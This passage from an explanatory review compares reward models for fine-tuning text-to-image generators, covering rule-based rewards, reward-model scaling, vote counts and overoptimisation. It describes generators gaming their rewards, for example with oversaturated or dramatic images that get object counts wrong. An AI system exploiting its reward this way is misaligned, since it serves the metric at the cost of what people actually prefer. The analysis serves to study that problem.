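On UniGenBench++, training on HPSv3 made the generator worse than the base model, while training on rules from the same source of human choices made it better. The two rewards also use different models. Qwen3-VL-8B, which checks the rules, is newer than the model behind HPSv3 and may understand images better. AutoRule also checks its rules with Qwen3-VL-8B, and it provides most of the improvement on this benchmark. But on short TIIF prompts, most of the improvement came from how AutoRubric-T2I chooses and weights its rules.

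Thirty graduate students also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the base model, and the other three came from generators trained on a single score, on AutoRule and on AutoRubric-T2I respectively. The students chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. The published margin of error, 4 points, is calculated as if all 600 votes were independent. If two people's votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the 600 votes carry about as much information as 62 independent ones, and the margin grows to 12 points. The result for AutoRubric-T2I would still be clearly above chance. The researchers didn't publish the other three shares, so we can't tell whether the students liked the images from the generator trained on a single score less than those from the base model.

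Rules learned from human choices can repeat the biases in those choices. In one list learned from HPSv3's data, the rule with the most weight rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another ranks composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, including the number of objects, when the picture looks much better. A generator could satisfy that rule by making a dramatic picture with the wrong number of objects. A developer can read a written rule and delete it before training, but using the rules requires up to 20 checks for every image.

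### Larger reward models and more votes

A larger reward model may make fewer errors of every kind. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardDance* with vision-language models of 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each reward model compares a new image with a reference image, one of the best the generator made for the same prompt before fine-tuning. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 with ReFL, and people then checked whether the images showed the main elements of 240 prompts.

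| Reward model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | FLUX.1-dev, match to the prompt | Seedream 3.0, match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

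Larger reward models generally produced generators that followed prompts better. Wu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data predicts the result of training better than its accuracy on familiar data. Seedream's results support this. Its score was 4.2 points higher with the 4-billion-parameter reward model than with the 2-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model was less accurate on familiar data. FLUX.1-dev did slightly worse with the larger of these two models, so the pattern isn't consistent.

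These human checks measure correctness, and an oversaturated picture of the right objects would pass them. Wu and colleagues base their claim that larger reward models resist reward hacking on the spread of the rewards late in training. With small reward models, the scores became nearly identical, which they interpret as a sign that the generator had collapsed to uniform images. With the 26-billion-parameter model, the scores still varied widely. But a larger model may give more extreme probabilities to the same images, so a wide spread in its scores doesn't prove that the images are varied.

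Other results suggest that the spread of scores is an unreliable warning sign. In *AutoRubric-T2I*'s experiments, HPSv3 had a much wider spread than the rule-based reward, but only HPSv3 visibly damaged the images. Ba and colleagues followed one prompt through a training run in which human experts dated the first damage to step 200. The standard deviation of the ICT scores fell only from 0.124 to 0.118 between steps 100 and 200, and did not drop to 0.082 until step 300. Measuring the variety of the images, as Passaro and colleagues did with DreamSim, would be a more direct test.

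More human votes also improve the reward, but slowly. Ban and colleagues trained generators with versions of their Arena reward model fitted to different numbers of votes, then measured how often each generator beat the base model. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with about 5.6 million. Gemini, not people, appears to have judged the comparisons. Multiplying the number of votes by 560 added about 10 percentage points, consistent with the slow growth Aouad and colleagues predicted.

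### Removing overoptimisation or delaying it

Better rewards seem to delay overoptimisation more often than they remove it. Long enough training on the Arena reward model still made the images worse, and PickScore eventually stalled or fell in the run trained on DiNa-LRM. Ba and colleagues also collected examples of damage from their two strong rewards, HP and ICT. Too much training on HP produced artifacts along edges and oversaturated colour transitions. The damage from ICT was milder, with images that were overly smooth and lacked depth.

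Delaying the point at which gold reward starts to fall can still be valuable. In the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to language models, larger reward models had a smaller coefficient $b$. With $a = 1$, halving $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to about 403 and raises the highest gain in gold reward from 1.36 to about 5.0. Gold reward still falls eventually unless $b$ is zero. No one has fitted this law to an image generator, so these numbers only illustrate how much a delay could help.

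None of these experiments shows that a new reward permanently eliminates overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues report no visible drift during long training with Pref-GRPO, but they didn't collect human votes along the way. Pref-GRPO's own reward can't reveal a decline either, because the win rates in a group always average 0.5, whether the images are getting better or worse. Every group also has a winner, so training keeps changing the generator even when all the images are already good. The first stage of the Pareto-guided method has fixed targets, so it can stop changing the generator once the images reach them. In the second stage, the targets rise with the generator's best scores, so errors in ICT and HP can again move the images away from what people prefer.
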